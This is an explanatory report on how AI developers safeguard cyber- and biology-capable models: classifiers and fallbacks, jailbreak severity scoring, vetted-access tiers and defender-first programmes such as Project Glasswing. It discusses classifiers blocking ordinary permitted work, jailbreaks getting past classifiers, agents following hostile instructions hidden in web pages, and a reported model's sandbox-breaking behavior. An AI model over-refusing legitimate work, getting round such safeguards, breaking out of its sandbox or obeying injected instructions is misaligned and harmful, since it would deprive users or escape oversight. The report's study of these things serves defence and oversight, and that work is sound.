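The bounty offers limited reassurance because a thousand hours is about 25 people working for one week, and a public release can attract far more effort than that in a day. The institute's result is probably better evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because skilled testers got part of the way in a short time. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, so the classifiers depend on monitoring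 to catch the jailbreaks that succeed.

The replacement cyber classifier that Anthropic trained in June blocks over 99% of attempts that use the one reported technique, but that figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. Anthropic says that when an attempt does get through, the model may give too little information to help an attacker. It also reported that researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic didn't say how many more false alarms the new classifier raises.

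Test results are hard to compare without an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic and some of its Glasswing partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 whatever its other features. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it.

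Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw at that time would have scored well above 0 because, in the example, no other tool could find it. The same output would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scale applies the marginal-risk test and has the same weakness, in that a jailbreak's score can fall because public models have become more dangerous. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. Critical is level 4 on the scale, so this does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

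### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

In Anthropic's early data, fallbacks occurred in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Almost all the people affected are likely to be innocent, because malicious users are so rare.

Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, or 50,000. Even if they catch all 100 malicious sessions, the other 49,900 flagged sessions, or 99.8% of the flags, are harmless. If the classifiers miss some malicious sessions, the harmless share is higher.

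The classifiers in this example catch every attacker and wrongly stop only about 5% of harmless sessions, but harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. Cutting the flags from 50,000 to 20,000 would spare 30,000 harmless sessions, but 99.5% of the remaining flags would still be on harmless ones. For half the flags to be correct, the classifiers could wrongly flag only 100 harmless sessions in the million, or about 0.01%.

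A single flag is therefore very weak evidence that someone means harm. It can justify a mild response, such as an answer from Opus, but it is a poor reason to close an account.

Attackers can also try more than once. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can cut off an account that keeps triggering the classifier. But a high block rate gives limited protection if nobody is watching for repeated attempts.

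In this example, a blocked request can be harmless without counting as a false positive in Anthropic's reports. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier flags something outside its intended scope. A penetration tester with a client's permission is harmless, but the classifier is supposed to flag their request for an exploit. Anthropic can therefore reduce blocks by making the classifier more accurate or by deciding to allow more, and users can't easily tell how much each contributed.

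### What this costs security workers and biologists

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the overcautious launch. He argued that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the practical alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for most users, but it is much weaker for people whose whole job falls within the flagged subjects, because for them Fable may be little more than an expensive way to reach Opus. As Box pointed out, security teams' sessions are not representative. A penetration tester could fall back to Opus almost every time and a novelist never, with the average still under 5%.

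The classifiers also affect programmers who do no security work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards probably explain the gap, and paddo stressed that the lost points came from tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. One false alarm can affect much of a long coding session, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user notices and switches back.

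Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and frontier-development classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that point. It explained that the charged categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September, which implies that its cyber classifier had a higher rate.

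Biologists lost more at launch because the safeguards broadly blocked biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so biologists bore much of the burden of giving everyone else the model sooner.

In August the company narrowed the block. After consulting a range of experts, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results, students and healthcare professionals benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional research and drug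 development.

The block is hard to narrow further because beneficial and dangerous biology can involve the same steps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A skilled malicious user can describe dangerous work as research of this kind, so a classifier can't rely on a user's stated purpose.

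### How versions 5.1 and 5.2 changed the design

In September, Anthropic kept the two-product design but allowed more cybersecurity work. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but it still sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and finding flaws in compiled programs to Opus. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards, partly because the model now allows searches for flaws in source code.

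Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, even though Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber abilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Security professionals who wanted to do more than find flaws therefore still had a strong reason to apply for access to Mythos.

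Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) again presents one underlying model, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests across Anthropic's chat and agent products recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If the September and November reductions applied to the same traffic, cyber blocks would be at about 16% of their summer level (0.4 × 0.4), but this is only a rough guide because Anthropic measured the two reductions differently.

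The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request. Flagged biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, but flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic describes Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as better in every area. The newer Opus models also have fallbacks for a narrow set of higher-risk requests, which suggests that Anthropic now considers them too capable to be the safe alternative in cybersecurity. If Fable keeps improving and the cyber fallback remains Opus 4.8, users whose harmless requests are flagged will lose more in answer quality.

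### Training a separate permissive model

OpenAI used a different design in April for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that it trained to be more permissive with security work and offered to vetted defenders. Other users kept the standard model. Google also has a specialised product. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reported the launch of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders in September.

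Anthropic's design is easier to update. The company can retrain a classifier without touching the model, and it replaced the cyber classifier in under three weeks in June. Updates don't reach everyone at once, though. The August biology change came first to Anthropic's own products, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. To change what a permissive variant will do, OpenAI has to retrain it and check that nothing else has changed, or add controls outside it. It also needs a new variant for each new base model, so defenders may have to wait for one. But extra training can teach a model new defensive skills, which switching off a classifier cannot do.

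Shared weights also make some audits simpler. A test of what Mythos can do applies to Fable's underlying abilities too, and comparing the two shows roughly how much the safeguards reduce performance, as with Terminal-Bench. With a separately trained variant, evaluators have to test both models in full, because the extra training may have changed behaviour unrelated to security. But classifiers change often. An evaluator who tested Fable's biology safeguards in June would have had to start again in August, while a variant stays the same until its developer retrains it.

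Either developer can revoke a customer's permissive access from its own servers. A Mythos customer who loses access can carry on with Fable, which behaves the same way outside the restricted subjects. A GPT-5.4-Cyber customer goes back to the standard model, which was trained differently, so some of their work may no longer run as before. OpenAI has an advantage if the danger comes from the variant's additional training, because it can withdraw the variant without changing the standard model. A weakness in Fable's classifiers affects the public product, so Anthropic has to repair them quickly or take Fable offline.

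The designs also fail differently. The model underlying public Fable has Mythos-level abilities, and someone who gets past both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals can use them. Someone who jailbreaks standard GPT-5.4 gets only that model's abilities, which may be weaker than the variant's if OpenAI's additional training added skills. The risks of vetted access are more alike, since someone who steals a defender's account gets a cooperative model under either design.

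Neither design solves the dual-use problem. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who does it and under what authorisation, and neither a classifier nor a more permissive model can verify a penetration tester's contract.

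## Checking who the user is and what they may do

Before a developer lets a penetration tester use its model to write exploits, it needs to know who the user is, whether their work is legitimate, and what they will do with the answer to this particular request. It can't learn this from the request alone, because an attacker could send the same one. Evidence on one of these points is easy to mistake for evidence on another. For example, a criminal can hold a genuine passport, and someone who trained for lawful work and has a testing certificate may still lack permission from the owner of the system they are targeting.

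OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run programmes that relax safeguards for vetted users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber started with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reported the launch of the programme's current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September.

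### What applicants have to show

Individuals mostly have to prove their identity. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, have a paid plan, and keep their hardware-backed passkey on a physical security key. Applicants then verify their identity. Willison noted that in April this meant submitting a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed.

Anthropic uses Persona too. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants must have the physical document in hand and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

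None of this shows that the applicant's work is legitimate. For that, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks everyone to describe their security work, and for Defense Access the description is most of the evidence. Red Team Access requires a good deal more. A company's in-house red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, has to provide:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months
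- the team's name, leader and approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report

A penetration testing firm can instead show one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted document or client reference from the past 12 months.

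Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. However, it asks organisations only to attest to their security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network connections. A false attestation gives the developer grounds to end access, but only once someone discovers that it is false.

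Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant organisation's security history and record of ethical operations. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, named governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology platforms as priority groups. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) pointed out that Google had published no selection criteria for an earlier restricted model. Fairwind applicants can now tell whether they belong to a priority group, but still don't know what record would be good enough.

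OpenAI said in April that it wanted clear, objective criteria and more automation. The factors it now considers include identity, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than trustworthiness, and a company probably couldn't assess it without judgement.

### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between access levels with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The standard GPT-5.5 service blocked the request or offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

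OpenAI then asked both models to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and ran it on the practice server. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so it helped more mainly because it was allowed to. The request included the website's address but no evidence that the user owned the site. At the highest access level, OpenAI therefore relied on its earlier vetting of the user and did not check the target.

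The current tiers divide the work along similar lines:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Sorting and checking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response | Standard safeguards stay on for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
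| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same defensive work as Blue | No default cap on an organisation's users |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 users; review involves the US government |
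| Google Fairwind | Organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, authorised attack simulation, malware analysis | Internal security teams only |

At OpenAI, a user's safeguards depend on both the model and the tier. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they get the same safeguards as the public. Every Anthropic tier includes Mythos 5.2, and the tiers differ in which cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes. Approval often has no effect until an administrator acts. OpenAI leaves the permissive setting off by default, and most organisations in Anthropic's programme must assign access to particular workspaces or roles. This keeps the capability away from colleagues who have no use for it.

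Several limits apply even to approved users. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier, along with any request where the user states malicious intent. Approval for cyber work does not lift the biology safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict ordinary approvals to internal work, so a security firm that wants to serve clients has to apply again. OpenAI has a separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for firms that want to build its models into their products and services.

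*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, 2026), an approval letter published by one recipient, shows how the permission worked in September. Anthropic stopped blocking dual-use activities by default for one organisation's account, but it kept the blocks on work such as ransomware and permitted only the uses the organisation had applied for. The letter described the technical change in broad terms, with basic penetration testing and bug bounty work as examples. An organisation that had applied to do only one of these could probably have done others without being blocked, although it would have broken its terms and could have lost access.

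### Vetting biologists

Biology programmes put more weight on the institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations OpenAI's mainline models, with a separate route to GPT-Rosalind, the company's specialised life-sciences model. Applicants must show that they have authority to apply and that the research fits their institution's mission. A university student could pass an identity check but would have trouble meeting those conditions alone.

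OpenAI also requires the institution to warrant that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and a named person who oversees access. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These requirements shift some of the daily checking to people who know the researchers and can walk into the laboratory, which an AI company can't. They work less well if the institution is careless or complicit.

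Anthropic has published less about the standards for its Life Sciences Verification Program. It developed the program with the US government and announced that the first participants had enrolled, but didn't give a number. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invite-only in September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply. Neither announcement lists the evidence a biologist needs, whereas a penetration testing firm can read in advance which documents will help.

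### Giving users the results without the model

A developer can avoid some of this vetting by offering a narrow product, such as Claude Security, which gives customers Mythos's findings without letting them use the model directly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a scan returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity rating, confidence rating and suggested fix. Customers who want help applying a fix use whichever models their organisation already has.

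Anthropic lets approved partners build similar products on Mythos. It now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

The product does more than an identity check to prevent use for harmful purposes, because it restricts what any user can do with a request, but it can still be misused. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but much important software is open source, and anyone can copy it into a repository. An attacker could use a list of unfixed flaws in someone else's program to write exploits with another tool. Limiting the scans to paying Claude Enterprise customers reduces that risk but also excludes many small teams.

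### How many get in, and how long they wait

OpenAI has reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations, and Google counted more than 650 partners at Fairwind's launch. Anthropic gives no total on its programme pages for its cyber or life sciences programme. None of the three gives a refusal rate on its programme pages, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies reject one applicant in a hundred or one in two. The totals aren't comparable, since an organisation might have one user or several hundred.

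Demand has affected Anthropic's waiting times. In July, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* set a target of two business days for a decision. After the October expansion, the target rose to seven business days. It is now two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though Red Team reviews are taking longer. Specialized Access has no target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. OpenAI and Google give no timetable.

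Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge mistakes in screening applicants. Anthropic said in July that it expected to wrongly reject some eligible applicants, and offered an appeal form. Rejected applicants can now also reapply after seven days. At OpenAI, support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to game, but an honest applicant who fails may not know what to correct.

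A security firm that is refused access can lose business as well as time. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models had become a source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. In April, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin had responded to a similar worry by telling reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to sign up, most of them large banks, technology companies and security vendors. Published criteria make favouritism harder, but established companies tend to already have the audits, accreditations and year-long bug bounties on Anthropic's list, so the list will favour them even if it is applied fairly.

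### An illustrative rule for granting access

A simple calculation shows why vetting can change a decision. The rule and its numbers are illustrative. Let B be the benefit if the applicant uses the model legitimately, H the harm if they misuse it, and p the probability of misuse. The expected benefit is (1 − p)B and the expected harm is pH, so the developer should grant access if

pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B/(B + H).

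Suppose the benefit of admitting a legitimate user (B) is 1 and the harm from admitting someone who misuses the model (H) is 1,000. The cut-off for the probability of misuse is then 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If 1 in 200 applicants would misuse the model, admitting one brings an expected harm of 5 and an expected benefit of just under 1, so the developer should refuse. If vetting lowers that share to 1 in 5,000 among those who pass, the expected harm falls to 0.2, and the developer should admit them.

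The same rule supports having tiers. If the worst harm someone could do with a lower tier were 50, the cut-off would be about 0.02, and the developer could admit even the applicants with a 1 in 200 chance of misuse. So it makes sense to ask more of people who want to write exploits than of people who want to analyse malware.

In practice, nobody knows H. Suppose the developer thinks H is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. The average is 5,050, which puts the cut-off just below 1 in 5,000, so the vetted applicants who passed comfortably before would now narrowly fail. The result depends mostly on the rare, very bad outcome, which is also the one the developer has the least evidence about.

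The misuse rate is nearly as hard to estimate. A developer might approve 2,000 organisations and catch none of them misusing access. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, roughly the original cut-off, even a developer that detected every case would have a 14% chance of finding none. Finding none would be good evidence against a rate of 1 in 200, but it couldn't establish a rate of 1 in 5,000.

The rule is also applied to applicants one at a time, which is a mistake if the checks can fail for many of them at once. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of misusing access. If the cases are independent, the developer will usually see no misuse and occasionally one case, which it may be able to contain. If there is instead a 1 in 5,000 chance that a single flaw in the vetting lets all 1,000 misuse access together, the average number of cases is the same, but the developer would face 1,000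 attackers at once if the vetting failed.

Shared weaknesses of this kind are realistic. A forged document that passes Persona's checks might work at more than one developer. OpenAI has already had a milder failure, a technical issue in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Blue accounts, asked their owners to apply again and apologised, but did not promise to restore anyone's access.

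Finally, the people who benefit and the people who suffer are often different. The user and the developer get much of B, while H might fall on a hospital with no connection to either. A developer that counted only its own losses would use too small an H and admit too many people. OpenAI's biology terms require most customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over access that broke the terms. This gives customers a reason to guard their access, though it protects OpenAI more directly than it protects victims. But a developer will probably admit too few people if the public blames it for a misused account and never hears about the defenders it refused.

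### Applicants who fit the checks badly

An independent researcher can prove their identity but has no employer to vouch for the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both therefore cap individuals at the lower tier. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so a researcher doesn't need a client or a second approval, but they still can't get Red Team Access to develop exploits. OpenAI says a few individuals may hold Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for one, and Fairwind is open only to organisations.

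The cap makes some sense under the rule, because a lone applicant offers less evidence, which makes p higher. Oddly, it also gives a skilled freelancer who has reported dozens of flaws less access than a junior employee on an approved team. If the freelancer sets up a company and earns a CVE credit in its name, they might meet Anthropic's evidence requirement for a testing firm without becoming more skilled or honest, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to everyone with the documents.

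Identity checks won't catch a malicious insider at a vetted firm, because the person's identity and employer are both genuine. If each of 75 approved users had a 1 in 5,000 chance of misusing access, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1.5%. Developers try to keep the group small and accountable. Anthropic lets a firm add only members of the team named in its application to Red Team Access, and Google requires partners to track employees' access and use. These measures limit the opportunities for misuse and make it easier to identify the culprit, but developers can't tell from vetting a firm what an employee will later decide to do, so after admission they have to rely on monitoring.

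An identity check is undermined if the verified user later shares the account. OpenAI's hardware key stops users from sharing access just by sending a colleague the password, but they can still hand over the key or let someone else use a logged-in computer. Anthropic's Team plans give cyber access to every user in the organisation, while its higher tiers require administrators to choose people individually.

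Seat limits can encourage people to share logins. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in all assigned workspaces until it is back under the limit. With a cap of 75, an administrator who adds a 76th user disrupts everyone's work, whereas two people who share one login may go unnoticed. Requiring company-managed devices makes sharing harder, at least if the company enforces the requirement.

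An AI agent acting for a verified user uses the permission attached to that user's account or project, but the user may not see each request. The agent might misread which systems are in scope, or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. More identity checks wouldn't help in these cases, because the user is honest.

OpenAI's terms make the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope. OpenAI also accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has listed, which makes a stolen key less useful to an outsider but doesn't control which systems the agent attacks. Anthropic's requirement that red teams limit outgoing connections is more relevant to scope, since a well-configured limit can stop an agent from reaching a system outside the test. However, the customer has to set up the limit correctly, and Anthropic has only the customer's attestation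 that it exists. Anthropic is also replacing long-lived API keys with short-lived credentials for software, which reduces the damage if one leaks.

A legitimate applicant in a disfavoured country may have no way to qualify. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, though the programme may expand. In October, Anthropic listed an organisation's operating environment among its grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

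The compulsion argument has some force, because an honest hospital security team may be unable to refuse an order from its own government. But it applies to everyone under that government's authority, however good their record or application. The hospital still has to defend itself against attackers who may have equally good tools. Anthropic replies that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A foreign defender's chances of getting Specialized Access therefore depend partly on a government that has no duty to protect it.

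## Giving defenders access first

Besides vetting who gets a dangerous capability, a developer can control when they get it. Differential access means deliberately giving some groups, usually defenders, a capability earlier or more fully than others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this with models that find software flaws.

The argument for it has three premises:

- The capability helps both attackers and defenders. If it helped only attackers, the developer should give it to nobody, and if it helped only defenders, everyone could have it at once.
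- Defenders can act on it before attackers obtain something as good.
- The early group can protect people outside it. For example, Microsoft can repair Windows for a hospital that has never used the model.

Acting in time is harder than it sounds, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix and get people to install it. For any one flaw, early access helps fully only if

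time to find + time to confirm + time to fix + time to install < head start.

The last step matters more as models improve. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and the Windows test showed how quickly Mythos can exploit a known flaw. An organisation that installs updates late could temporarily be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw.

### Matching the approach to the model and the defender

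The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* is a guide for developers who want to put this idea into practice. It complains that developers tend to ask how criminals might misuse a capability without asking which defenders could safely use it. If a developer denies the capability to everyone, attackers may still steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, and defenders will be unprepared. The paper calls this an "offensive overhang", and offers three approaches:

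| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities, or ones that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers | Complicated to run, and can slow legitimate defenders |
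| Deny by Default | Capabilities that would give small groups the power of a state, or make the usual process for reporting flaws obsolete | A few defenders under close monitoring | Leaves most defenders without the capability |

To choose between them, a developer rates the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state), using a scale in the paper that comes from the UK AI Security Institute. A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. According to the paper, skill is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on factors such as how cheaply attackers can use that skill.

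The developer then rates defenders on maturity (how well and how securely they could use the model) and criticality (how much damage an attack on them would do). Keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems, score highly on both. Low-maturity critical actors run essential services but may lack the staff to use the model or keep it secure. Lower-criticality force multipliers run less important systems but can strengthen other people's defences.

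Giving access only to mature organisations favours those that are already well defended. Water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities are often attacked and have little money for security, so the paper recommends choosing early users whose work protects others. For the most dangerous models, it suggests operators could keep access to themselves and run simulated attacks for other organisations as a service.

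### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to Deny by Default. When the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block its most dangerous answers. The company planned to develop those safeguards on a less capable Opus model first.

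The examples in the announcement suggest why Anthropic was worried. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The vulnerability was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

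Anthropic chose the early users and named 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations would get access. Some coverage gave 40 as the total, but Anthropic later put the total at about 50. The announcement's only stated criterion for the unnamed organisations was that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement described no way for other organisations to apply.

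Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, partners were to share what they learned "to the extent they're able", which gave them a lot of discretion over what to share.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations. Explaining its choices more fully than it had in April, Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it announced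 that Glasswing members would move into the Specialized Access tier of its verification programme.

By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

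Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it has published much better figures for these. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early counts of reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
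| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover every Claude model that Anthropic used for this work, so they don't measure Mythos Preview alone.

### OpenAI's wider admission of defenders

OpenAI's trusted-access tiers, which let defenders apply instead of waiting for an invitation, were closer to Manage Access. On 11 May the company launched Daybreak, which combines its models with a code-security tool and a network of partners. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* noted that companies could also ask OpenAI to scan for vulnerabilities, so they didn't need the skills to search themselves.

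In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support to defenders with fewer resources, and hoped they would use it within six months. It gave priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. It also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, whose members include public hospitals and schools, to train an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

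The two companies' approaches differed less for the strongest abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. This fits the 2025 paper's advice to give fewer people access as a model's abilities grow.

Giving access to many defenders reaches some whom a developer would never think to invite, but a short list is easier to monitor. It is hard to tell which approach has prevented more harm, because OpenAI reported money, members and partner products in its September announcement, while Anthropic counts flaws on its dashboard.

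### Whether repairs keep pace with discoveries

Glasswing's results leave little doubt that the capability helps both attackers and defenders. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. This work enabled the maintainers to fix the flaw, but it would also have been useful to an attacker.

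There is much less evidence that defenders can act in time, at least in open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. Reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling reports was overloaded. The first reason no longer explains much, because by November all 1,596 of the May reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have no known patch. Some of these may be duplicates or flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, but the backlog is still large.

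The pace of fixes depends on how quickly people can check and patch flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Outside security firms check many of the findings before they go to maintainers, which also takes time. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 as valid, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says limited capacity is holding up many confirmed flaws. The company therefore holds a growing list of unfixed flaws in other people's software, which would be very useful to a thief.

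Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, users patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers. The result also suggests that many defenders could have made a lot of progress without access to a restricted model.

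In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without details. Anthropic does publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once it reveals the details, anyone can check them against the hash, which stops Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterwards. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious.

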